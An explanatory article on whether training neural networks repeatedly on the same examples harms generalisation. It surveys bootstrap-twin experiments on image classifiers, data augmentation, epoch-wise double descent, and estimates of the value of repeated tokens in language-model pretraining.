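# Does reusing training examples harm generalisation? Evidence from repeated data in neural network training

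## What counts as reusing a training example, and what is it compared with?

A neural network learns by adjusting itself to examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text whose next word it has to predict. Training usually runs through the same collection of examples many times, because the network rarely learns everything useful in one pass. Image classifiers commonly train for dozens of passes, but developers of large language models had so much text that for years they often used only one. An old statistical worry is that repetition may lead a network to fit the accidents of its particular examples and then do worse on everything else. Whether that happens, and how badly, depends partly on what the repeated training is compared with.

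### The training step and its losses

The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights w. A loss function ℓ(w; x) scores how badly the network does on an example x. At each step the program takes a small group of examples, the minibatch, works out the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

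$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(w; x_i)$$

Here B is the batch size and η is the step size, or learning rate. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a standard example in which training for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, in minibatches of 256, takes 450,000 steps. Each image contributes to 90 of those steps.

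The training loss is the average of ℓ over the training set. The population loss is the average of ℓ over everything the source of the data could produce. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) treat it as the real target in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*. Nobody can compute it, so researchers set some data aside before training and use the average loss on that data, the held-out loss, as an estimate. The generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the network is overfitting.

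### Why a repeated example gives a biased gradient

The gradient from a fresh example is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, meaning that its average over possible draws of the example equals the population gradient. This holds because the example has not yet influenced the weights. On a second pass it no longer holds, because earlier steps moved the weights to lower the loss on that example. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, therefore places the change at the end of the first epoch. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the gradient of any randomly sampled training example as unbiased, but this refers to estimating the gradient of the training loss, for which it is true on every pass.

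A network with a single weight can show how reused examples differ from fresh ones. Let w be a guess at the mean of a noisy quantity, with loss (w − x)². The true mean is 0, and four noisy draws come out at 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8. Repeated passes over these draws, with steps that shrink over time, settle at their average, 0.5. This leaves an excess squared error of 0.25 that further passes don't remove, because the gradients from the four draws at w = 0.5 are −1.0, 0.2, 1.4 and −0.6, which cancel, so w stops moving. A fresh draw would give a gradient of 1.0 on average, which would move w towards 0. With n fresh draws, the expected excess is the noise variance divided by n, so it keeps shrinking as n grows. The training loss doesn't reveal the error, since it is lower at 0.5 (0.21) than at the true mean (0.46).

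Training on reused examples can still help even though it makes the gradient biased. Suppose w starts at 2 instead, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the current draw. One pass over the four draws brings w to 1.48, an excess of 2.19. A second pass over the same draws brings it to 1.14, an excess of 1.30, while four new draws would bring it on average to 0.97, an excess of roughly 0.95. The second pass helps because w started so far from any sensible answer that even reused draws move it in the right direction. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville expect a similar result in real networks, where extra epochs usually lower the training error by enough to make up for the wider gap between training and test error, unless the training set is extremely large.

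In theory, reusing data can be as good as using fresh data or very harmful, depending on the problem. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) reports that in some linear-regression settings, k passes over a dataset match one pass over k times as much fresh data. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in which one extra pass ruins a good solution.

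### The forms that reuse takes

The simplest form of reuse is to train on the whole dataset several times. Each pass uses every example once, and the order may change between passes. The epoch count R includes the first pass, so R = 4 means the first pass and three repeats. Some papers count only the repeats. For example, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) gives the same run a count of 3.

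Language-model developers often repeat only part of their data, such as a small collection of good mathematics text, and use fresh web pages for the rest of the run. An average epoch count is misleading in this case. For example, a run of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) might consist of 90 billion fresh tokens and a one-billion-token mathematics collection used ten times. The total tokens D are 100 billion and the unique tokens U are 91 billion, so the ratio D/U is about 1.1, even though the mathematics collection was used for ten epochs.

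A program can also take several steps on one minibatch before loading the next, for instance when loading data is slower than computing on it. The repeats then happen back to back instead of an epoch apart.

Duplicates in the training data are a form of unintended reuse. Web crawls collect copied pages, so a run with one nominal epoch may still contain many repeats. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, cite evidence that removing duplicates improves the resulting models. Duplicates cause a different problem when a copy of a training example is in the held-out data, because the held-out loss then partly measures recall. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, considered this problem when comparing their model Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model. Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text, which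 might have included some of the test passages, so they put more weight on other kinds of test.

Altered copies are a borderline case of reuse. Image training usually crops or flips each picture at random, so two passes rarely present identical pixels. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) used a few altered passes in place of fresh data in one experiment that had too few new pictures.

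### Two comparisons, and a law to put numbers on them

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 million parameters (N, the number of weights) in three ways: on one billion tokens once, on the same billion four times, and on four billion different tokens once.

A data-matched comparison sets the four-pass run against the single pass. It is useful to someone who has a billion tokens, cannot get more, and is deciding whether to keep training. A compute-matched comparison sets the four-pass run against the run on four billion fresh tokens. These two runs take the same number of steps, so any difference between them comes from the repetition.

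The law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs, widely known as the Chinchilla scaling law, helps to show how far apart the two yardsticks are. The runs covered more than 400 models, by the count of Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Chinchilla Scaling*, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. To predict how well a finished model will do, the law adds up three parts:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

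E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of language, while A/N^α and B/D^β are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training. (B here is a fitted constant, not the batch size.) Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations there is a best split between model size and tokens, roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives constants for C4, a public collection of web text: A is about 521, B about 1,488, E about 1.87, and both exponents about 0.353. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for the three runs, in nats per token.

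| Run | Unique tokens (U) | Total tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.65 |
| Four passes over the same text | 1 billion | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | outside the law |
| One pass over fresh text | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.27 |

A loss of 3.65 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 39, and 3.27 to about 1 in 26. The second decimal is not very reliable. Lovelace and colleagues found that these constants account for 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, compared with 99% after refitting, and Besiroglu and colleagues also dispute Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. The general form of the law has held up better than any particular set of constants.

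The four-pass row has no prediction because, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), every run used to fit the law lasted a single epoch. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the law's last term to both a finite number of optimisation steps and a finite sample of text. In a single-epoch run, steps and text increase together, so one symbol, D, can stand for both. Repeating data adds steps without adding new text. The law does not predict how much of the last term extra steps alone would remove, so this has to be measured.

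Suppose, for illustration, that the four-pass run ends at a loss of 3.40. That is 0.25 better than the single pass and 0.13 worse than the run on fresh text, so a researcher could truthfully report that reuse helped or that it hurt, depending on the comparison. The law can also be used to calculate v, the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. It predicts a loss of 3.40 after about 2.3 billion fresh tokens, so the three billion repeated tokens were equivalent to about 1.3 billion fresh ones, and v is about 0.43. At v = 1 repeated tokens are as useful as fresh ones, and at v = 0 they add nothing. Overfitting can make v negative.

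Nakkiran and colleagues made the compute-matched comparison for images by running identical code on 50,000 pictures for 100 epochs and on five million pictures for one epoch. They propose it as a replacement for the usual practice of judging a network by its generalisation gap. Many modern networks reach almost zero training error, so the gap is nearly equal to the test error. A large gap also does not show that reuse did harm, because a network trained without repeating any pictures might have ended with the same test error.

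### Why the supply of text makes this pressing

The Chinchilla law implies that training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and so to the square root of compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that compute for pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) grows 4× a year and web text 1.03×. At those rates, a compute-optimal run needs twice as many tokens each year, while the stock of web text grows by 3%. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolate that a model with ten trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, the archive behind most open web datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

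Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. At the time of the estimate, the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4× a year. At that pace, they would reach the usable stock of about 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

The 400 trillion figure is already based on the assumption that reusing data helps. Villalobos and colleagues start from 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web (with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion), keep the 10% to 40% that they judge good enough for training, and multiply the remainder by three to five to allow for repeated epochs. If repeats were worthless, there would be no multiplier, and with training sets growing 2.4× a year, the forecast date would be one to two years earlier. The size of the web is uncertain by a much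 larger factor, so the forecast is imprecise with or without reuse.

A shortage of text has not stopped progress so far. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites OpenAI's measurements of how well its successive base models predict held-out code as evidence that pretraining still produces gains. Data run short sooner in narrower fields. Lovelace and colleagues note that in mathematics, code and languages with little written material, the available data are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available compute could process, and repetition is then the simplest way to use the remaining compute.

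## How far do image classifiers trained on reused pictures fall behind those given new ones?

On small photographs, classifiers trained on reused pictures often have error rates no more than a few percentage points higher than those given new ones. Most of the evidence comes from the compute-matched comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which networks that reused pictures did almost as well as those that trained on new ones. The gap is small partly because training stops when the network has learned its pictures, and partly because the program randomly crops or flips each picture on every pass.

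### A twin that never repeats a picture

Nakkiran and colleagues pair each ordinary training run with a twin that has the same architecture, batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of steps, but uses only fresh examples. If f is the network from the ordinary run and f^fresh is its twin, then after t steps

$$\text{TestError}(f_t) = \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}}) + \left[\text{TestError}(f_t) - \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\right]$$

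The first term on the right is the error the network would have reached with unlimited data and the same compute. The term in brackets is the extra error from reusing data, called the bootstrap error. The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method that treats one sample as if it were the whole population and draws from it repeatedly, much as SGD does when it makes several passes over the same data.

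The twin of a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10 would need five million pictures, but CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, has only 50,000 for training. The researchers therefore used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to produce six million pictures, and labelled them with a classifier that had 98.5% accuracy. They used five million for training and the rest for testing, and named the collection CIFAR-5m. Both runs use the same synthetic pictures, so their artificiality favours neither. The pictures are a decent but imperfect substitute for real photographs. A large convolutional network correctly classifies 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test pictures after training on 50,000 synthetic pictures, compared with 96.8% after training on 50,000 real ones.

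Each run processed five million pictures in batches of 128, or about 39,000 steps. The researchers first trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network), a plain fully connected network and a vision transformer on reused pictures, and all three stayed close to their counterparts trained on new ones. Other standard architectures gave the same result at learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.001. The researchers also sampled 500 random convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters to cover a wider range of designs, and these often ended within 3% of their counterparts.

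Three points is a small loss for a model trained on a hundredth as many pictures, but not a negligible one on this task. A ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 CIFAR-5m pictures mislabels 10.6% of the test pictures, so an otherwise identical model that did three points better would make over a quarter fewer mistakes.

The researchers ran a second test on real, larger photographs from ImageNet. They merged 63 of its categories into "hunting dog" and 59 into "bird", which gave about 155,000 pictures. The ordinary run trained on 10,000 of them for 120 epochs. A matching run that never reused a picture would have needed 1.2 million, so they approximated it with just under eight epochs on the full 155,000, altering the pictures at random each time. The two runs again had similar test errors. This is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-5m test, because the comparison run used each picture about eight times instead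 of once, and because the task is easy (a ResNet-18 trained on the 10,000 pictures can reach 95% accuracy).

The twins also help explain why some networks generalise better than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters to a fully connected one with 1.2 billion, which can represent every function that the convolutional one can. Both fitted 50,000 pictures almost perfectly, yet the convolutional network did much better on the test set. Their twins, trained on new pictures, differed by nearly the same amount. The convolutional network learns faster from new pictures, and it keeps most of that advantage when the pictures repeat. The usual explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the training set and SGD happens to steer the convolutional network to a better one, but this can't account for the gap between the twins, which have no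 fixed training set to fit.

### When training stops, and which error is measured

The gap stays small only up to a certain point in training. Nakkiran and colleagues stop both runs once the ordinary run's training error falls to 1%, or at the planned number of epochs if that comes first. After that error reaches 1%, the ordinary network has almost nothing left to learn from its pictures and its test error stays roughly flat, while the network given new pictures keeps improving. With enough extra steps, the gap would therefore grow in any setting where new pictures can still improve the network.

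When the researchers varied the number of pictures, a larger set brought the model trained on reused pictures closer to the one given new pictures, but it had a bigger effect on how long training took to reach 1% error. The first passes over a small dataset therefore help nearly as much as fresh data, and more pictures help mostly by allowing training to continue for longer.

The size of the gap also depends on how error is measured. A classifier gives each label a probability, and ordinary test error is how often the most probable label is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues instead use soft error, which is one minus the probability given to the correct label. They found that the gap was often smaller by this measure, and they also had a theoretical reason for using it. Suppose that among blurry pictures of a certain kind, 90% show cats and 10% show dogs. With unlimited data, a network learns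 to give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and always answers "cat", so it is wrong 10% of the time. A network that has fitted a finite training set exactly tends to answer "cat" for about 90% of new pictures and "dog" for the rest, more or less regardless of which animal each picture shows. It is wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Both networks have a soft error of 18%, so in this example soft error does not reflect the extra mistakes that reuse causes when a user wants one answer per picture. On CIFAR-5m the gap in ordinary error was still reasonably small, though less regular.

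Test loss behaves very differently from soft error. The loss on a picture is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. Once a network has fitted its training pictures, further steps keep enlarging its weights, and it gives higher probabilities to all its answers, including wrong ones. If the probability of the correct label on a misjudged picture falls from 0.1 to 0.001, soft error rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, but the loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9. The ResNet-18 that reused its pictures ended with a far higher test loss than the one given new pictures, even though their soft errors were close. Researchers usually judge language models by held-out loss, so a small gap in soft error between image classifiers is weak evidence about how reuse affects language models.

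### Where the gap grows

Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps with small training sets and without random cropping and flipping. They also expect large gaps when test error rises and falls again during training.

The same paper includes a simple regression example. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates, only ten of which vary much, and a linear model has to predict one of those ten. With 20 examples, too few to determine 1,000 weights, the model does far worse than its twin trained on new examples. If the model has to predict only the sign of that coordinate, which no linear model can do exactly, and has 100 examples, the gap to the twin stays small even though the gap between training and test error grows. The two cases differ in both sample size and target, so the example doesn't isolate a single cause.

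Other researchers have rarely tested the claim directly. *Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) reports a comparison in which 10% of the training labels were wrong. This noise raised the test error of both kinds of run, but it raised it more when the run reused its examples. A fully connected network trained on reused examples also fell behind the same network trained on new ones after fewer steps than a convolutional network did. More recent work, such as *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025), uses the statistical idea of the bootstrap to explain how noise in the gradient helps a network generalise, and does not compare reused with fresh data.

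The evidence supports the claim that reusing pictures does little harm only for image classification with mostly correct labels, tens of thousands of pictures and random alterations, and only until the network has learned its training set. Under those conditions, a network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 pictures does nearly as well as one trained once on five million different pictures. At 1,000 epochs, the gap would probably be much larger, because further training on the same pictures would help little, while training on new ones would help a good deal.

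### Random alterations as partial renewal

The alterations make the ordinary run less repetitive than its epoch count suggests. The usual recipe for CIFAR pictures adds a four-pixel border, cuts out a random 32-by-32 square and mirrors the result half the time. Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, count 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions of each picture. The CIFAR-5m runs used this recipe, so in 100 epochs a network trained on about 75 different versions of each picture, and only about a quarter of its views were exact repeats.

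An altered copy still helps training less than a new picture does. Hoffer and colleagues measured the correlation between gradients from different pictures while training a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10. After five epochs, a picture's gradient had a correlation of 0.56 with that of an altered copy, 0.42 with that of another picture of the same class, and about zero with that of a picture of a different class. By the end of training, the first two correlations were 0.13 and 0.04. The gradient from an altered copy therefore overlaps with the original's more than a different picture's would, but by the end the overlap is slight.

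Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how many extra real pictures a network trained without alterations would need to match the accuracy of one trained with them. They trained ResNet-18s both ways on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 pictures similar to CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve of accuracy against dataset size for each case. At 50,000 pictures, a varied mixture of 14 colour and geometric changes called TrivialAug improved accuracy as much as about 100,000 extra pictures would have, in effect tripling the dataset.

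TrivialAug's value fell as the dataset grew, because it also produces pictures unlike any in the real collection, and these start to hinder training once there are enough real pictures. Mirroring alone was worth less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 pictures, a figure extrapolated beyond the available data. Geiping and colleagues also tested making a fixed number of altered copies in advance. Replacing each picture with one TrivialAug copy lowered accuracy, but two or four fixed copies gave most of the gain from making new copies on every pass. On test pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, strong alterations were worth more than almost any number of extra ordinary pictures.

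Nakkiran and colleagues used the twins to study how altering pictures helps. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, cropping and flipping made almost no difference to the twin, which never repeats a picture. In the ordinary run, these alterations delayed the point at which the network had learned its training set, giving it more useful steps. They also narrowed the gap between the two runs somewhat. But they made the twin clearly worse for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and for a fully connected network, perhaps because these designs handle shifted pictures poorly.

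### Several copies of one picture in the same step

Networks normally see one altered copy of each picture per epoch. Hoffer and colleagues instead put M differently altered copies of each picture into the same minibatch, keeping the learning rate and number of epochs unchanged. Accuracy rose for every image classifier they tried, but each step required M times as much compute. To check that the gain did not come just from more views of each picture, they compared a ResNet-44 trained with ten copies per batch with one trained with batches ten times as large for ten times as many epochs. Both saw each picture equally often, and the network trained with copies was 0.5 points more accurate.

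*MultiGrain* (2019) reports a gain even when the batch size is fixed, so that the copies replace other pictures. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (Fort, Brock and colleagues, 2021) tested this more carefully by choosing the learning rate and length of training separately for each number of copies.

| Study | Network and data | Copies per picture | Accuracy with one copy | Accuracy with several | Extra compute |
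|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffer and colleagues | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 93.7% | 95.43% | 40× |
| Hoffer and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet | 8 | 58.25% | 62.31% | 8× |
| Hoffer and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 | 76.3% | 76.86% | 4× |
| Fort and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant, ImageNet, batch of 4,096 | 8 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 2× |
| Fort and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, batch of 1,024 | 4 | 72.1% | 73.7% | none |

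The CIFAR-100 comparison is the most informative about reuse. Batch size and the number of steps were held fixed, so the network saw each picture equally often whether its altered copies arrived in the same batch or epochs apart. Putting the copies in the same batch raised accuracy by 1.6 points, although the network fitted its training pictures more slowly. Fort and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that using only one altered copy of each picture adds randomness to the gradient that hurts generalisation, and that averaging over several copies reduces it. They argue that the randomness from drawing different pictures, by contrast, helps generalisation.

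With small batches the benefit was less clear, because using many copies usually took more training steps to help. Using many copies also gave worse results than using one when training ran well past its best length. At larger scale, though, Fort and colleagues used 16 copies per picture and reached 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet after only 34 epochs. Training used about 540 altered views of each picture in that time, so pictures can be reused heavily even when there are few epochs.

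### Test error that rises and then falls again

The gap is expected to grow when test error follows epoch-wise double descent, in which error on new pictures falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this pattern in *Deep Double Descent* by training ResNet-18s of various widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR pictures, a fraction of which had random wrong labels. The wrong labels stayed the same in every epoch, so a network could eventually memorise them.

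The effect of longer training depended on the size of the network. In networks too small to fit the training set, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, as in textbook overfitting. In large networks, test error rose until training error was close to zero and then fell again. The proposed explanation is that test error suffers when the number of examples a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, which grows with training time, is close to the size of the training set. The network can then barely fit the wrong labels, and doing so distorts its other predictions. With more training, it fits them with less distortion.

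Repetition is essential to this, because a network that trains on the same mislabelled picture for hundreds of epochs ends up learning the wrong label. If it trains on each picture only once, the correct labels of similar pictures outweigh the wrong one. The peak also comes near zero training error, so on a badly labelled dataset the 1% stopping rule of the twin experiments could end a run close to its worst point.

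Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found no epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training, in any setting they checked without added label noise. To find how much noise the effect needs, Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 10% wrong labels, ten times for each setting. The rise appeared only in the standard and wider networks, and only from about 2.5% wrong labels. At the standard width, the second fall reached a lower error than the first when 2.5% to 5% of labels were wrong. At 10%, the first fall reached a lower error, so stopping early would have been better. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues had found a case at 10% in which the end of training was better, so the noise level above which early stopping is better probably depends on the learning rate and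 other settings.

Stephenson and Lee also doubt the explanation. If double descent depended only on how many examples the network could fit, it should also occur without label noise. They propose that noise affects the features a network learns quickly, while it learns some useful features slowly, and these improve its answers only later. When they removed fine detail from the pictures, keeping only the 100 strongest patterns of variation, the rise in test error disappeared, though accuracy fell somewhat. In another experiment, they replaced the last layer's weights with the values that very long training would approach and left the other layers alone. This also removed the rise, and test error was as low as under ordinary training or lower.

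Epoch-wise double descent is avoidable or absent in most practical training. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers do not expect the related rise and fall in error with model size when they stop training early, and studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally do not show it. The epoch-wise effect matters mainly to people training a large network on a moderately mislabelled dataset. In that case, the common rule of ending training after a few epochs without improvement may stop it in the first dip and miss a lower error hundreds of epochs later.

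## How much is a repeated pass worth when a language model is pretrained?

In 2019 developers still trained most language models on many passes through the same text, much as they do image classifiers. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) listed 100 epochs for OpenAI's first GPT model and 40 for Google's BERT, and argued that this wasted compute. Text needs no labels, so developers could collect more of it from the web and train on the larger collection once, for the same number of steps.

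The main experiment compared two training runs of a 45-million-parameter model with equal compute. One run made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass over 450 million. The ten-pass run took 65,000 steps to reach its best loss. The single-pass run matched that loss in 20,000 steps, making it about 3.3 times faster. For an 18-million-parameter model, the speed-up was 1.9 times.

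*Galactica* (2022), the report on a family of language models for science, seems to provide contrary evidence. The models trained for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs. Held-out loss fell through four epochs at every model size, and only the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, began to overfit at the start of the fifth.

The two results are compatible, because the Galactica runs show only that repeating text was better than stopping. The developers didn't train a comparison model on fresh text, so the runs can't show how much better fresh text would have been.

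### Four hundred models on the same web text

Muennighoff and colleagues measured that loss in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly on C4. In the central experiment, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens, and varied only how much of the text was new. They trained models with 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters on 55, 84 and 178 billion tokens respectively, or about 20 tokens per parameter. For each model, they cut the unique text to a half, a third and so on, down to one forty-fourth of the total, and made up the difference with repeats. The smaller collections were always subsets of the larger ones, and the text was reshuffled after each epoch.

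The single-epoch runs always had the lowest loss, but a few repeats raised it only slightly. The 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss 0.5% higher than the one that made a single pass over 178 billion. The C4 constants for the Chinchilla law imply that a single pass over only 44 billion tokens would have ended about 4.6% above the 178-billion-token run, so the three extra passes closed roughly nine-tenths of the gap. The same pattern appeared on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text.

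Muennighoff and colleagues also tested the finished models on 19 language tasks, including reading comprehension, common-sense questions and summarising. They rescaled each score so that 0 is the level of guessing and 100 is a perfect score. The averages for the C4 models were as follows.

| Epochs | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
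| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Up to four epochs, repetition made no clear difference to these scores. At 44 epochs, the models had lost about 30% of their average score. The last column is less reliable than the other two because it comes from one model per row instead of five. One of the 19 tasks also has only 56 questions, and the 8.7-billion-parameter model's score on it fell from 18 at four epochs to −23 at seven. That drop accounts for about two of the 3.3 points the average lost between those rows.

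### A formula for fading repeats

To predict runs they had not carried out, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla law with the effective data D′, the amount of fresh text that would produce the same loss. They assumed that each pass over a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. After R epochs over U unique tokens, the effective data are then

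$$D' = U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2 U + \dots + (1-\delta)^{R-1}U$$

This is a geometric series, and its sum is

$$D' = U + U\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left[1-(1-\delta)^{R-1}\right]$$

Now write R* for (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and the sum becomes

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

While the number of repeats, R − 1, is much smaller than R*, the right-hand side is close to U × R, so repeated text counts almost as much as fresh text. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches a maximum of U(1 + R*). Fitting the law to 182 of their runs gave an R* of about 15.4 and therefore a δ of about 0.06, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

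Suppose a developer has one billion unique tokens. With R* rounded to 15, the formula gives these values.

| Epochs | Total tokens | Equivalent fresh tokens | Worth of a token in the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 billion | 1.97 billion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion | 0.85 |
| 8 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion | 0.65 |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion | 0.38 |
| 50 | 50 billion | 15.4 billion | 0.04 |
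| No limit | No limit | 16 billion | 0 |

Training for 16 epochs on one billion tokens gives about two-thirds of the benefit of training once on 16 billion different tokens, and no number of epochs gives more benefit than those 16 billion would. Going from 16 epochs to 50 triples the training compute and adds the equivalent of another five billion fresh tokens.

### How well the runs pin down the ceiling

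The first rows of that table are much more reliable than the last one. The estimate of R* depends heavily on a second discount in the full law, which applies to parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of unique text. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only the repeated tokens, R* fell from 15.4 to 2.9. When they kept both discounts but replaced the exponential approximation with the exact geometric series, δ was about 0.01, which puts the ceiling near 96 times the unique text. The exact series fitted slightly better, but they adopted the approximation because it is simpler to interpret.

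Under the three versions, four epochs on a billion unique tokens are worth 2.9, 3.7 and 3.9 billion fresh tokens. The ceilings for unlimited epochs are about 4, 16 and 96 billion. The runs therefore support the view that a few epochs are worth a good deal, but they provide little evidence about the value of unlimited repetition.

Lovelace and colleagues also found that much of what the discounts seemed to explain was error in the base law. That law used the C4 constants, which came from another group's training runs and fit these runs poorly. With those constants, adding the two discounts raised the share of variation that the law explains across all 182 runs from 45% to 79%. With constants refitted to the single-epoch runs, the law explained 86% without the discounts and 93% with them.

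The law also can't represent a run in which extra epochs raise the loss, since D′ never falls below U. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such runs and left most of them out of the fit, reasoning that a developer can stop earlier.

### Reading the value from measured curves

A more direct method is to train the same model on many different amounts of fresh text, draw the curve of loss against tokens, and find where the loss of a repeated run falls on it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, did this with loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits that a model needs to encode each byte of held-out text. Their formula for v, the value of a repeated token, is

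$$v = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

Here U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would bring a model of the same size to the same loss in one epoch.

In one example, a model of about 59 million parameters reached 1.0308 bits per byte after two passes over 25 billion tokens, and 1.0296 after one pass over 50 billion. On the curve for fresh text, a loss of 1.0308 corresponds to 46.2 billion tokens, so the second pass was worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, which gives a v of 0.85. This estimate is fragile because the curve is so flat there that a change of 0.002 in the measured loss, about the size of the noise between runs, can move v as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

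The main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, seven budgets from 5 to 300 total tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs, all on web text from Common Crawl. Runs with the same model size and budget differed only in their data. Chai and Xiong added shorter single-epoch runs so that the curve for fresh text would extend down to the small amounts of unique text in the most repetitive runs.

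A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens, whatever the budget. The values above 1 are probably noise, because the differences in loss between one and two epochs are close to the smallest the experiment can detect. On five kinds of text, including books, code and Wikipedia, a second pass gave a 59-million-parameter model 98% to 101% of the improvement it got from doubling the fresh data.

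Later epochs were worth less, and the drop was larger at small budgets. At 300 tokens per parameter, v fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to about 0.65 after eight. At five tokens per parameter, it fell from about 0.9 to zero or below. Since v is an average over all the repeated tokens, the last passes were worth less than v. At the smallest budgets, v was about 0.6 after four epochs, so the run was worth 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 times its unique text. After eight epochs v was at most 0.1, so the run was worth at most 1.7 times its unique text, which means the last four passes made the model worse.

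A separate set of runs gave every model the same billion unique tokens, so larger models had less text for each parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Unique tokens per parameter | Value of a repeated token, 2 epochs | Value of a repeated token, 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | 17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 252 million | 4 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 511 million | 2 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

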